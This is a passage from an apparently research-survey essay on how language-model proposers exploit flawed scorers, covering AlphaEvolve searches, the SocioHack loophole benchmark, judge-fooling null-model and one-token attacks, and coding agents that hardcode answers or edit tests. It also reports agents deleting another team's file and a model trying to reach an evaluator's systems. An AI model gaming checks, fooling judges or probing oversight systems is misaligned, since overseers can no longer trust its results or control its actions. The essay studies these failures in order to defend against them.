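The counterfeit list and the messages to the guards came from the outer layer. Both depend on code or text that the language model wrote, so an inner search that only adjusts numbers couldn't have produced them.

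Another kind of exploit arose when the scorer checked a condition at only some points. Suppose a function must be positive everywhere, but the scorer tests it at 1,000 evenly spaced points. A function that dips below zero between those points can still pass. If the dips improve the score, an inner search that adjusts the function's values a little at a time will tend to create them, even if neither layer has any information about the gaps between the test points. A person reading the final program might see a sensible optimization method and no code aimed at the scorer.

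Their first problem, which came before they invented search mode, is harder to classify. They asked the language model to propose a function directly, and the scorer estimated certain integrals numerically. Every search eventually found a very irregular function for which these estimates were badly wrong, giving it an impossibly high score. The outer layer seems responsible because the language model wrote the functions, but some of the false gain may have come from the thousands of simple transformations of each function that the scorer also tried.

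### Noise and crashes in a search for misuse detectors

Google DeepMind researchers encountered both a noisy scorer and a flawed one in the same project. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In one large search, AlphaEvolve generated and scored about 2,500 probe designs.

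The score improved sharply at the start, but the researchers believe much of this was luck. Training a probe begins from random numbers, and some of these happen to suit the scoring formula. The improvement on separate test data was smaller than the search scores suggested, but the weighted error still fell from 3.53% for the starting design to 2.53% for the final one. This closed about half of the gap to the best performance the researchers thought possible.

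A related search wrote prompts meant to get past the model's safeguards, so that the team could test its detectors. The scorer counted a missing response as a success, so some early searches got credit for prompts so long that they crashed the servers. A blind proposer that sometimes copies and repeats parts of a prompt could also find this exploit, since it requires only a long prompt.

### How well the checks worked

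Checking the output directly worked best where the scorer's author could specify what a complete answer contains. In the cache study, the repaired scorer requires exactly the right number of tokens, with no repeats and no positions outside the text. It marks a program that breaks these rules as invalid instead of just giving it a low score. Poudel and colleagues also propose that OpenEvolve reject any edit outside the permitted part of a file and state this restriction in the prompt.

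A direct check can take little computation, even after the search has finished. Oved and colleagues went through the programs from each search in order and re-ran one only if it would have become the new best, which took about six re-runs per search instead of 200. They recommend recording one coverage number for each candidate during the search, such as the number of jobs scheduled, which would make the re-runs unnecessary.

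Rerunning a program doesn't expose every exploit. The Cloudcast plans that used an exploit produced the same false cost when rerun, because the simulator took its prices from the plan. Oved and colleagues caught them by comparing the network described in each plan with the real one. Removing these plans lowered EvoX's advantage over independent sampling on that task from 8% to 5%.

Changing the scoring rule had mixed results. Kramár and colleagues started counting a missing response as a failure, which reduced the problem with overlong prompts, but they say that surprising failures of this kind were common. In the function-guessing experiment, Georgiev and colleagues allowed the model that had the formula to reply only "yes" or "no", and counted anything else as "yes". This stopped it from stating the formula, but it still answered many questions incorrectly. The resulting programs did better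 than programs that couldn't ask questions, but were less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from several random starts to deal with noisy scores. They also recommend running a small trial search first and tracking extra measurements that the search doesn't optimize. If those measurements improve less than the score, researchers can look for the cause before running a longer search.

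Mathematicians can often eliminate numerical errors. On one problem, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast scorer that used rounded arithmetic with a slower one that used exact fractions. They also worked on a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest object that can get around the corners of a corridor. They estimated a volume of 1.84 but claimed only the 1.81 they could verify rigorously.

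*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a stricter version of this check. The exponent describes how quickly the number of operations needed to multiply matrices grows with their size, and AlphaEvolve modified a program that searches for a smaller upper bound on it. Each candidate ran for about five hours. After the search, the researchers converted the solution to exact fractions and recomputed everything, replacing each logarithm with a bound rounded in the safe direction, so the certified result can't depend on a rounding error. This kind of check can't catch exploits that come from a wrong formula or a missing condition, because exact arithmetic doesn't correct the formula it evaluates.

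The AlphaEvolve team also tried to find flaws before a search began. Users can first test the set-up on a small scale while a critique agent, a language model prompted with a list of known kinds of exploits, looks for weaknesses in the scorer. Bäuerle and colleagues report that users found its warnings helpful and that it caught common problems early. Exploits still appeared often during searches, so many users started with a short search, watched for suspicious progress, repaired the scorer and started again. Bäuerle and colleagues acknowledge that many of their tools were simple first attempts and that there is little evidence yet of how well they work.

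## At an equal budget, which way of searching finds the most loopholes?

The audited runs can't show which search method finds the most loopholes, because most runs found no exploit and nobody had a full list of each scorer's flaws. The SocioHack benchmark starts from such a list. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), Liu and colleagues gave four search methods the same number of attempts at rule systems with known loopholes and counted how many each method found.

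### Rules with a list of known loopholes

SocioHack has 72 simulated environments. In each one, a language model plays someone, such as an airline passenger, who is subject to a set of rules, and writes a plan to earn as many points as possible. The model isn't asked to find loopholes.

- The 32 historical environments use real regulations with loopholes that people discovered and regulators later closed. The team removed the amendments that closed them and kept these as the answer key.
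- For the 20 synthetic environments, a language model wrote new rules around planted loopholes of familiar types. People then edited the rules so that the loopholes were discoverable but not obvious.
- The 20 fictional environments move the synthetic ones to invented worlds while keeping the same rules and loopholes. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 460*, mentions one in which a hospital has become a "restoration sanctum".

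In the airline environment, a passenger earns one point for each dollar saved and 50 points for arriving. A flight with a stopover sometimes costs less than a direct flight to the stopover city, so a passenger can buy the longer trip and get off early, a practice called hidden-city ticketing. The answer key has ten amendments for this environment, including one that routes checked bags to the final destination.

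### How a plan gets its score

The proposer receives the rules, the point system and the patches so far, but not the list of actions the simulator recognizes or the document describing each action's effects.

1. The proposer writes a plan in ordinary language.
2. A plan that breaks a patch or has the wrong format earns nothing.
3. For other plans, a second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, acts as the simulator. It identifies which listed actions the plan contains, estimates their consequences from the hidden document and calculates the points.
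4. When a plan exploits a loophole, Gemini writes a patch that forbids it, and the search adds the patch to the list for the next round.

The loopholes are flaws in the rules and the point system. The simulator can also have flaws, because its only input is the text of a plan.

### Four ways to spend 60 attempts

Each method had 60 plans per environment, and the main experiments used the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B.

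**Best-of-N** used all 60 draws without feedback from patches. **Repeated prompting** worked in rounds and added the growing patch list to each new prompt. **Evolutionary prompting** kept a population of plans and chose two parents, favoring high scores. A language model then combined them and mutated the result, so this was not a blind search.

**Reinforcement learning** used ten rounds of six plans, with the same growing patch list. After each round, it adjusted the model's weights to make the better plans more likely. A valid plan earned between 0 and 1 for its rank within the round, plus a bonus of 0.5, or of 1 if it beat the best score so far.

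The table shows recall, the share of the answer key that a method's strategies matched. Recall counts every strategy a method found, including best-of-N plans that did not score highest.

| Method | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary prompting | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

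Reinforcement learning led on the historical rules, but best-of-N beat it by 8.5 points on the fictional ones.

The historical percentages are all consistent with an answer key of ten patches per environment, or 320 in total. If so, reinforcement learning found 196 patches, best-of-N 172, evolutionary prompting 171 and repeated prompting 137. Reinforcement learning's lead of 24 patches over best-of-N would be about 1.9 standard errors if each patch were an independent test. But a single plan can match many patches at once (one airline plan matched nine of the ten), so the lead is less certain than that.

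A model also judged which strategies matched which patches, and the two versions of the paper report different checks of its decisions. In the earlier version, two people agreed on 83 of 100 pairs, and the judge agreed with them on 78% of those. It accepted 12 matches that they rejected and missed 6 that they accepted. In the revised version, the judge agreed with the human labels on 93 of 100 pairs. Liu and colleagues warn that the judge may give broad strategies too much credit, which would favor any method that puts many tricks into one plan.

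Oddly, best-of-N also gained 16 points when the same rules moved to an invented world, while reinforcement learning barely changed. With only 20 environments, some of that could be chance. Differences in this kind of comparison are often hard to separate from noise. In *SPLICE* (2026), for example, best-of-ten and two iterative searches averaged within two points of each other on science questions, with an uncertainty of about nine points.

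The wording may also matter. When Liu and colleagues asked outright for a loophole, the model refused much more often in the synthetic environments than in the fictional ones. It almost never refused during best-of-N, but realistic institutional language might still have led it to write more ordinary, good-faith plans. If so, the model has a plausibility prior that weakens when the setting changes.

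### Does training take a model beyond what it already writes?

Liu and colleagues explain the historical result by arguing that methods without training stay close to what the model already writes, and that changing the weights lets a search move on after a patch closes its first loophole. The airline plans fit this explanation. Repeated prompting kept returning to hidden-city ticketing with different pairs of cities, while reinforcement learning combined it with comparing fuel surcharges, taking only hand luggage, and keeping frequent-flyer accounts off the booking.

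However, only 13% of the historical strategies from reinforcement learning, and the same share of those from repeated prompting, used a mechanism that was absent from the best-of-N strategies. By this measure, training mostly led to loopholes that the untrained model could also find.

The team also tried penalizing the model for moving away from its original behavior. On three regulations, average recall was between 67% and 73% with the penalty and 70% without it. If the advantage came from moving away from the original model, the penalty should have reduced it. But ten small updates may not have moved the model far enough for the penalty to matter, and one patch more or less in a single environment shifts these averages by about three points. Randomness in the model's word choice had a clearer effect. Recall rose to 80% with more randomness and fell to 57% with less.

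The order in which the strategies appeared gives another test. The next table shows historical recall from each method's first few strategies.

| Method | First strategy | First 5 | First 10 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 33.75% | 45.62% | 51.56% | 53.75% |
| Repeated prompting | 31.87% | 40.00% | 42.81% | 42.81% |
| Evolutionary prompting | 43.44% | 50.31% | 53.12% | 53.44% |
| Reinforcement learning | 44.37% | 57.19% | 60.94% | 61.25% |

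Reinforcement learning led best-of-N by 10.6 points after one strategy and by 7.5 points at the end. Best-of-N therefore gained more from its later strategies than reinforcement learning did, which we wouldn't expect if independent draws were stuck near their starting point. Repeated prompting looks much more stuck, since it found nothing new after its first ten strategies.

The early lead is hard to attribute to training, because the first six plans in each reinforcement-learning run came from the model before any update. If the first strategy usually came from those six plans, the two methods that worked in rounds with a patch list should have started about level, but they were 12.5 points apart. Chance may explain part of this gap, and so may runs in which the first strategy appeared only in a later round.

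These figures also don't measure how many attempts a method needs to find its first exploit. A method that needed 40 plans to produce its first strategy could have the same recall in the first column as one that needed two. Liu and colleagues came closer to measuring this speed when they multiplied the penalties in the point system by up to 20. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole but had only a limited effect on how many the search eventually found.

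Reinforcement learning also depends on what the model already writes, because it can reinforce a trick only after the model has tried it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), which studies how models learn to fool a judging model, the starting model used a known type of trick in 19 of 174,760 responses. At that rate, 60 attempts would have less than a 1% chance of including one. The researchers planted examples in the model's training data before they began. SocioHack's loopholes are much easier to find, since best-of-N found over half of the historical ones in 60 attempts.

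Liu and colleagues point out that each fictional environment concentrates its weaknesses around a planted loophole, so further rounds add little once a search has found that loophole. This explains why reinforcement learning would lose some of its advantage, but not why it fell behind best-of-N.

Too little training may be one reason. Models trained only on the historical environments did better on the fictional ones than models trained directly on the fictional ones. The best of them was more than 15 points ahead, with recall above 67%, which is higher than best-of-N. But that model had trained on many other environments, so the budgets were no longer equal. It was also the best of several saved versions, so the optimizer's curse probably inflates its result.

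### Why did repeated prompting do worse than independent draws?

Repeated prompting gave the model more information than best-of-N but found 35 fewer historical patches. The patches may have hindered the search. Once a patch forbids hidden-city ticketing, a plan that combines it with a new trick earns nothing. Best-of-N's independent draws don't have this restriction, so a plan can reuse an old trick and still get credit for a new one. A list of forbidden tricks might also keep the model focused on them, which would fit the many hidden-city variants.

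The patch list can't fully explain the result, because reinforcement learning worked under the same kind of list and had the highest recall. Reinforcement learning used the scores to update the model, while the prompts in repeated prompting included the patches and the point system but not the earlier plans and their scores. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of feedback from scores. Testing a search like FunSearch, which uses scores without changing the model's weights, would help to distinguish them.

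Other experiments suggest that iteration doesn't have to narrow a search. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin and Fokkens, 2025) found that a model gave more varied answers, of similar quality, when it could see its previous ones. In *SimAuthor* (2026), where models wrote scientific simulators, 100 iterative attempts beat about 380 independent ones on all six tasks, using roughly as many tokens. Those tasks rewarded honest progress, and neither experiment banned ideas the model had already used. Even in SocioHack, repeated prompting beat best-of-N by two points on the synthetic environments.

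### Why did evolutionary prompting drift away from feasible plans?

Evolutionary prompting matched best-of-N on historical recall, but a judging model rated its strategies less feasible. They averaged 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 2.8 for both repeated prompting and reinforcement learning.

Its airline plan began with an ordinary $107 saving from buying two separate tickets. It then added supposed ways to avoid detection, such as "micro-entropy pulses" and imitating human biometrics, none of which is a real industry practice. About a third of the category labels on its historical strategies were for getting around technical controls, compared with 1% for reinforcement learning.

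Liu and colleagues blame the repeated rewriting of plans to raise their scores, with nothing to keep the plans grounded in fact. The simulator may have contributed. If a plan is described as undetectable, the simulator might leave out the penalty for getting caught. The search would then use that plan as a parent and elaborate on the claim. In that case, the search was exploiting the simulator as well as the airline's rules.

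The plausibility prior can weaken when each rewrite starts from the last. The same language model wrote fairly realistic plans under the other methods, but selection over many of its rewrites produced implausible ones. This doesn't always happen, since evolutionary prompting scored slightly higher for feasibility than repeated prompting on the synthetic environments.

### Remembering loopholes or discovering them

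The historical loopholes are public, and news reports and forums have described many of them, so a model can find one by remembering it. About half of the historical strategies that reinforcement learning found also appeared when the team simply asked the model for loopholes. Clark finds the high scores unsurprising because the tasks mostly test capability.

In the pharmaceutical patent environment, reinforcement learning found loopholes in the order in which the authorities had addressed them, in 2003 and 2013, and then found some that nobody had yet closed. Finding the open ones isn't clear evidence of discovery, because bills before the US Congress already proposed to close them and the model may have read about them too.

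In the fictional environments, only 9% of the strategies from reinforcement learning overlapped with the answers to direct questions. Invented names make it harder for a model to recall a specific case, but refusals also left fewer direct answers to compare. The planted loopholes still belong to familiar types, so a model could recognize them without having seen the rules before. Best-of-N's lead here suggests that independent draws were enough to find many loopholes of this kind.

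Strategies that matched nothing in the answer key aren't necessarily new loopholes. According to Liu and colleagues, most were compliant behavior that happened to earn points. Reinforcement learning produced 29 of these unmatched strategies on the historical set.

### Could the model predict the scorer?

A proposer that knew how the simulator scores plans could exploit that knowledge directly. Liu and colleagues tested whether the model could predict which of two plans the simulator would score higher. It was right 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Distinguishing such a small advantage from luck would take about 700 comparisons.

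The model therefore had little detailed knowledge of this scorer, but its plans matched many of the loopholes. General knowledge of regulations and the published point system seem to have been enough. The check is less informative about the trained model's success, because training can favor whatever the simulator rewards even if the model can't predict which of two plans will win. Even a proposer that understood the simulator quite well would also find it hard to tell apart two plans with nearly equal scores.

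### The missing blind proposer

All four methods used a language model to write every plan, so SocioHack compares ways of using a model's knowledge and can't show how much that knowledge helps compared with random variation. A blind version would be fairly easy to build by picking random combinations from the simulator's hidden list of actions and passing them straight to the scoring step. However, whoever wrote that list knew the loopholes, so the search might not be fully blind.

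*Penumbra* (2026) compares guided search with naive and unguided searches in a related setting. It looks for responses that fail regulatory obligations by making small edits until the evaluators' verdict changes. Across eleven obligations, with the same number of records for each method, guided search pulled ahead early and stayed ahead, while the naive and unguided searches were indistinguishable. Much of the guidance is a rule that makes more attempts where earlier edits changed the verdict most often. A search can follow this rule without understanding the obligations, so the lead doesn't necessarily come from knowledge of them.

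## What do language models know about scorers, and do they use it?

The case that language models find flaws quickly depends on whether they know what scorers of a given kind tend to reward and can turn that knowledge into a high-scoring candidate. It also depends on whether they do so when nobody has asked for an exploit.

Knowing about a scorer and exploiting it don't always go together. A model may describe a trick accurately but never use it, or find one by accident while trying to do the task properly. In the SocioHack experiments, the proposer could barely predict which of two plans would score higher, but it still found many of the loopholes. So a low exploit rate isn't evidence that a model knows little about the scorer, and a high rate may just mean that the scorer is easy to fool.

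### Copying a judge's vocabulary

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running prompt optimizers on contract review, compliance checks and code assessment. One model diagnosed why cases had failed, another proposed changes to the prompt, and the system kept a change only if the pass rate didn't fall.

In the compliance work, an agent had to find faulty clauses and explain each fault. A judging model compared each explanation with a human reviewer's. One of the optimizer's changes made the agent wrap every explanation in stock phrases full of the judge's preferred terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision at finding defects didn't change.

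Wahi treats the whole gain as camouflage, but some of it may have been a correction. The same paper describes a judge of this type failing a correct explanation because a standard phrase was missing. If the judge had been rejecting good explanations, adopting its vocabulary would have moved the score closer to the true value. Precision at finding defects doesn't show whether this happened, because it doesn't measure the explanations. The samples were also small, with at most 19 cases in each compliance suite. No single total of 19 or fewer gives both percentages, so the two rates probably cover different sets of cases.

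It isn't clear how the optimizer found the judge's preference. Wahi writes in one place that the optimizer observed the weight the judge gave to certain keywords, and in another that nothing in the history of changes pointed to it. In Wahi's description, the diagnosing model saw failed cases along with the judge's verdicts, which could easily reveal that a phrase was missing. The case is therefore good evidence that a model can use a judge's feedback to get a higher score, but weak evidence that the model knew the judge's preference beforehand.

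### When the author and the judge are the same model

A proposer might be able to predict what a judge will score highly because both are the same model. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested such a set-up with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One copy of the model commented on a college application essay and scored it from 1 to 10. Another copy used the comments to rewrite the essay, and this process was repeated five times. Pan and colleagues started from 23 human-written essays and varied how much of the earlier conversation each copy saw, which gave 92 sequences of essays per model. Three human readers scored each version with the same rubric.

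With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the readers' scores and stayed high when the readers' scores fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation was the only category in which both scores kept rising. The gap was smaller with GPT-4.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and the judge exploited the same shortcuts because they were the same model, but one of their controls fits this explanation poorly. A fresh copy of the judge, which saw each essay without the conversation, gave scores close to the human readers'. If the author had been exploiting flaws built into the model, the fresh copy should have overrated the essays too.

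The gap also became statistically insignificant when the author and the judge saw different amounts of the conversation. The shared conversation seems to have made the judge more generous, which the author could benefit from without any knowledge of judges.

Pan and colleagues also describe a concurrent study of feedback loops, led by a different researcher named Pan, in which a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to increase engagement. The tweets became more toxic, according to simulated readers. The score left out toxicity, so the model could cause this side effect just by following the score.

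### A hand-designed exploit, improved by blind search

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) came closest to separating knowledge from random variation. It built "null models", which return the same text whatever the question, so their answers have no true value. On the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, a judging model compared this text with GPT-4's answers to 805 questions.

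The researchers first had ChatGPT write dozens of persuasive texts, such as claims that the answer met every criterion. The judge, a version of GPT-4, preferred these less than 1% of the time. The researchers then designed a response by hand, using their knowledge of the template that presents the two answers to the judge. Finally, they added a string to the start of this response and improved the string by random search, which tried small changes and kept those that made the judge more likely to pick the null model.

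The table shows how often each judge preferred the null model, after a standard correction for answer length.

| Judge | Hand-designed response | With random search added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.8% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3, 70 billion parameters | 0.4% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3, 8 billion parameters | 2.9% | 95.4% |

The best verified score for a real model at the time was 57.5%.

With GPT-4 as the judge, most of the gain came from the knowledge built into the hand-designed response. Random search was ineffective on its own, but it added about ten points in at most 384 steps when it started from that response. Against the Llama judges, the hand-designed response had almost no effect on its own, and a longer random search of 8,192 steps produced nearly all of the gain. Zheng and colleagues didn't report a win rate for random search alone against these judges, so the hand-designed response may still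 have given the search a useful starting point.

As with the partial exploits described earlier, the search could build on small gains because it tracked the judge's probability of choosing the null model, which could rise even when the final choice stayed the same.

A judge's agreement with people on ordinary answers did not predict which exploit would fool it. The larger Llama judge matched human preferences 68.8% of the time and GPT-4 matched them 69.2% of the time, but the same response fooled the Llama judge 0.4% of the time and GPT-4 76.8% of the time.

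The useful knowledge in this study came from people. ChatGPT's own attempts drew on general ideas about persuasion and failed. A stronger model might do better, since AlphaEvolve's fake override messages exploited the way another model reads its instructions. Hiding the judge's exact template would not have helped much. When Zheng and colleagues tuned the string on paraphrased templates and tested it on the official one, the smaller Llama judge still preferred the null model 92.1% of the time.

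Some judges have flaws that can be exploited without designing an attack. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4o accepted answers consisting only of punctuation, such as a colon, as correct up to 35% of the time. The words "Thought process:" with nothing after them fooled two large open models 60 to 90% of the time.

Blind search could find flaws like these very quickly. One judge in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* accepted a lone opening brace as the answer to 63% of maths problems. A proposer that submitted one of the 95 printable characters at random would try the brace once in 95 attempts on average. The untrained language model in that study used a known trick only about once in 9,200 responses. Its plausibility prior kept it away from a flaw that random typing would reach about a hundred times sooner, although someone would first have to decide to try one-character answers.

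### Coding agents that can read the tests

A test suite can reveal more than a judge because it often contains the expected answers. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems and put the test script and most of the test cases in the same folder, holding back up to ten cases per problem. The agents had ten minutes per problem and could read or change any file.

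An agent could cheat by writing the expected answers into its program or by editing the tests. Gabor and colleagues separately counted heuristic solutions, which are programs that work for some inputs and guess on the rest, for example by printing 0 whenever the input is large.

| Agent | Correct solutions | Hardcoded answers or edited tests | Heuristic solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 77.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
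| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.1% | 2.1% | 20.7% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.6% | 0.7% | 0% |

These figures cover the 145 problems with clear specifications, so 0.7% is a single problem. Gemini deleted the test files in another 3.4% of cases, but only after passing the tests, probably because it was trained to tidy up.

All three agents had the access they needed, and editing a test file takes little skill. The low rates are therefore better evidence of the agents' inclination than of their knowledge or ability.

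Attempted shortcuts also don't always succeed. About four fifths of Claude Code's heuristic solutions failed the visible tests, as did two of its three hardcoded ones. But three heuristic solutions passed even the held-out tests, because the test cases for that problem were poorly chosen.

The agents cheated far more on the other nine problems, where the tests rejected valid answers. For one problem, any pair of numbers with a certain property is correct, but the tests accept only one arbitrary pair, so hardcoding that pair is almost the only way to pass. Codex hardcoded answers on four of the nine, Claude Code on three and Gemini on two. Gabor and colleagues consider it debatable what a model should do in such a case. Nine problems are too few to rank the agents, but all three cheated more on them, which suggests that their inclination to cheat depends heavily on whether an honest solution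 can pass.

EvilGenie had no version in which the tests were hidden, so it doesn't measure the effect of seeing them. Wahi offers a rough comparison. In early runs, agents with file tools found old result files in their workspace that contained the expected answers. They copied the answers and scored 47 out of 47 on contract analysis. With the files and tools removed, the score on the same task was 68.1%. Across six suites, the runs with access all scored 100%, and the runs without it scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

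Removing the tools may have lowered some of those clean scores by making honest work harder. But to pass one of the 47 contract cases, the agent had to report a harmless full stop as a serious violation. No honest analysis would produce that answer, so a perfect score was itself a sign of copying.

A prompt can also change what a model knows about exploits. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, planted automatically detectable exploits in command-line tasks and varied how much the prompt revealed about them. The study tested whether warnings prevent only the exploits they describe or also ones that nobody anticipated. But a detailed warning is risky, because it gives the model the knowledge it would need to cheat.

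### Do examples of exploits make a model use them?

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* provides causal evidence, because the researchers controlled which exploits the model had seen in training. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 2,000 of its own correct maths answers, after replacing about a quarter of them with examples of 14 known exploits. Each exploit made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the fine-tuning data. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, using a judging model's verdict as the only reward.

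On hard problems, at least one trick became common in 12 of the 21 runs that began with planted examples. None did in the three control runs without them, even though they used the most easily fooled judge. The direct test of whether larger doses of planted examples led to more exploitation just missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

The researchers also predicted which trick would take off first. Suppose the model uses a trick in a fraction r of its responses, and the judge accepts it with probability a. With 256 responses per training step, the trick earns an average of

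256 × r × a

rewards per step. A trick that appears in 2% of responses and passes 60% of the time earns about 3.1. One that appears in 0.5% and passes 90% of the time earns about 1.2, so the model should learn the more common one first, even though the judge is less likely to accept it.

In all 12 runs, the first trick to take off was the one with the highest product of the judge's acceptance rate and the trick's frequency in the model's responses. Acceptance rate alone would have predicted the first trick in six runs, and frequency alone in only two. The proposer's habits therefore matter as much as the scorer's weak points in predicting the first exploit.

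Those habits largely determined which flaw the proposer exploited first, but the scorer had more influence on which exploit finally dominated. In three of four runs with two planted tricks, the trick that the judge accepted more often started slowly but had replaced the other by the end.

No trick became common on easy problems. On a hard problem, often none of the eight answers that the training method compares is correct, so an accepted trick may be the only answer to earn a reward, and the update then reinforces it more strongly. This resembles the EvilGenie result, although EvilGenie only observed what agents did, while this experiment changed the model's weights.

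The planted material was exploits themselves, not text about reward hacking. An article explaining that judges accept near-empty answers would give a model that knowledge without demonstrating the behavior, and might present it as something to avoid. Such text could raise the exploit rate by making the trick familiar or lower it by teaching the model to disapprove of it, and we can't tell from this experiment which would happen.

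Examples in the prompt can have a similar effect without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents built from six frontier models. The agents shared a record of their teammates' submissions. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, although they rarely did so when working alone.

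The example may have taught some agents a trick they would not have thought of, and it may also have signaled that cheating was acceptable. A follow-up suggests it did more than teach one trick. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

### Capable models cheat at very different rates

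In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, the strongest models do not cheat most often, which suggests that knowledge of scorers is not the main driver of exploitation. The tracker covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat while doing ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models, cheated in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, from the same generation, in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

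Gray Swan counts both tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to finish a job as cheating. In one case that Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. The cheating rates therefore don't directly measure how often models would exploit a scorer in program search. Even so, it is hard to explain a nearly eightyfold difference between models by what they know about scorers.

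*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), also reports that more capable models didn't try to cheat more often, though every model it checked sometimes tried. The tests were cybersecurity tasks in which a model must find a hidden string within set rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* lists rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. With 475 runs per model, the differences among the three OpenAI models could easily be chance.

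AISI concludes that training methods, including alignment training, substantially affect cheating. The models' written reasoning also shows that knowing about a cheat is different from being inclined to use it. Some models considered whether an action would be cheating and held back, while others went ahead. Often the reasoning didn't mention the issue, so it's impossible to know whether the model had recognized the action as a cheat.

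In one AISI test, a configuration error made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. As in EvilGenie, the model couldn't succeed honestly, though a single case doesn't show how much that contributed to the cheating.

"A language model" is therefore too broad a description of a proposer. A blind search whose random edits hit a particular flaw 5% of the time would find it about six times faster than a model that exploits it in 0.8% of its proposals, and about 13 times slower than a model that does so in 62.8%. Experiments with these two models could lead to confident but contradictory conclusions about language models in general. Vaid's results also show that one model can behave quite differently depending on which earlier submissions it sees.

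### Does inclination matter if selection keeps every exploit?

One reply is that whether a model means to cheat doesn't matter in a search, because selection favors high scores either way. On this view, a well-behaved model would only make the search take longer to exploit a flaw in the scorer.

The reply is right that a proposer can exploit a flaw by accident. An early version of Wahi's system was supposed to improve the prompt of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. One change replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then produced text without any ratings, and the scoring program silently filled in a 3 for everything. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the search promoted the broken prompt. The change required no knowledge of the scorer, and a random deletion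 could have had the same effect.

Even a low rate of cheating can make an exploit likely over a long search. At 0.8% per proposal, the chance of at least one exploit in 200 independent proposals is 80%. However, an average over 25 scenarios could reflect a high rate on one scorer and none on the rest.

Selection can keep only what the proposer produces. An engineered exploit, such as a counterfeit list, is very unlikely to arise by accident, so a model that knows how to build one protects the scorer for as long as it refrains from doing so. Refraining does little to prevent mistakes such as a dropped line of code or a deleted rubric. A model that very rarely cheats may still make them, and a benchmark that looks for cheating may not count them.

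Selection can also weaken the restraint. Program searches commonly show the proposer their highest-scoring candidates, which is close to what Vaid's agents saw when a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. After an AI reviewer had turned down a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. This suggests that a search should remove a known exploit from the history instead of leaving it there with a warning.

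Keeping groups of candidates apart may help too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Random edits would also build on an exploit in a parent candidate, but they would carry nothing over to the next scorer. Vaid's agents, by contrast, were more than twice as likely to cheat on a new problem.

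## When does an informed proposal repay its cost?

A language-model call can cost thousands of times as much as a random edit, so a proposer that finds an exploit in fewer candidates may still cost more overall.

### The break-even rule

The wait for a first exploit averages 1/p candidates. If generating a candidate costs g and scoring it costs s, the average cost of a first exploit is (g + s)/p. Let I stand for the informed proposer and B for blind search. The informed proposer is cheaper when

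p_I / p_B > (g_I + s) / (g_B + s).

If its candidates cost 50 times as much in total, its exploit rate must be more than 50 times as high.

Suppose one in 10,000 random edits is an exploit, compared with one in 100 of a model's proposals. The model then needs a hundredth as many candidates on average to find one. Suppose also that a random edit costs almost nothing to make, a model call costs one cent, and processor time costs 3.6 cents an hour. These invented prices give the following average costs.

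| Time to score one candidate | Blind search (10,000 candidates) | Informed proposer (100 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| 10 seconds | $1.00 | $1.01 |
| 1 minute | $6.00 | $1.06 |
| 5 hours | $1,800 | $19 |

When scoring takes one second, the informed proposer costs ten times as much as blind search, even though it needs only a hundredth as many candidates. The two break even when scoring takes about ten seconds. Beyond that, the informed proposer is cheaper because each candidate it avoids saves an expensive evaluation. In the matrix-multiplication search described earlier, each candidate ran for roughly five hours.

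The rule assumes that each proposer's exploit rate is constant. If the search learns from earlier scores, that rate can change, so the proposers should be compared by the average total each spends before its first exploit.

### What feedback costs in tokens

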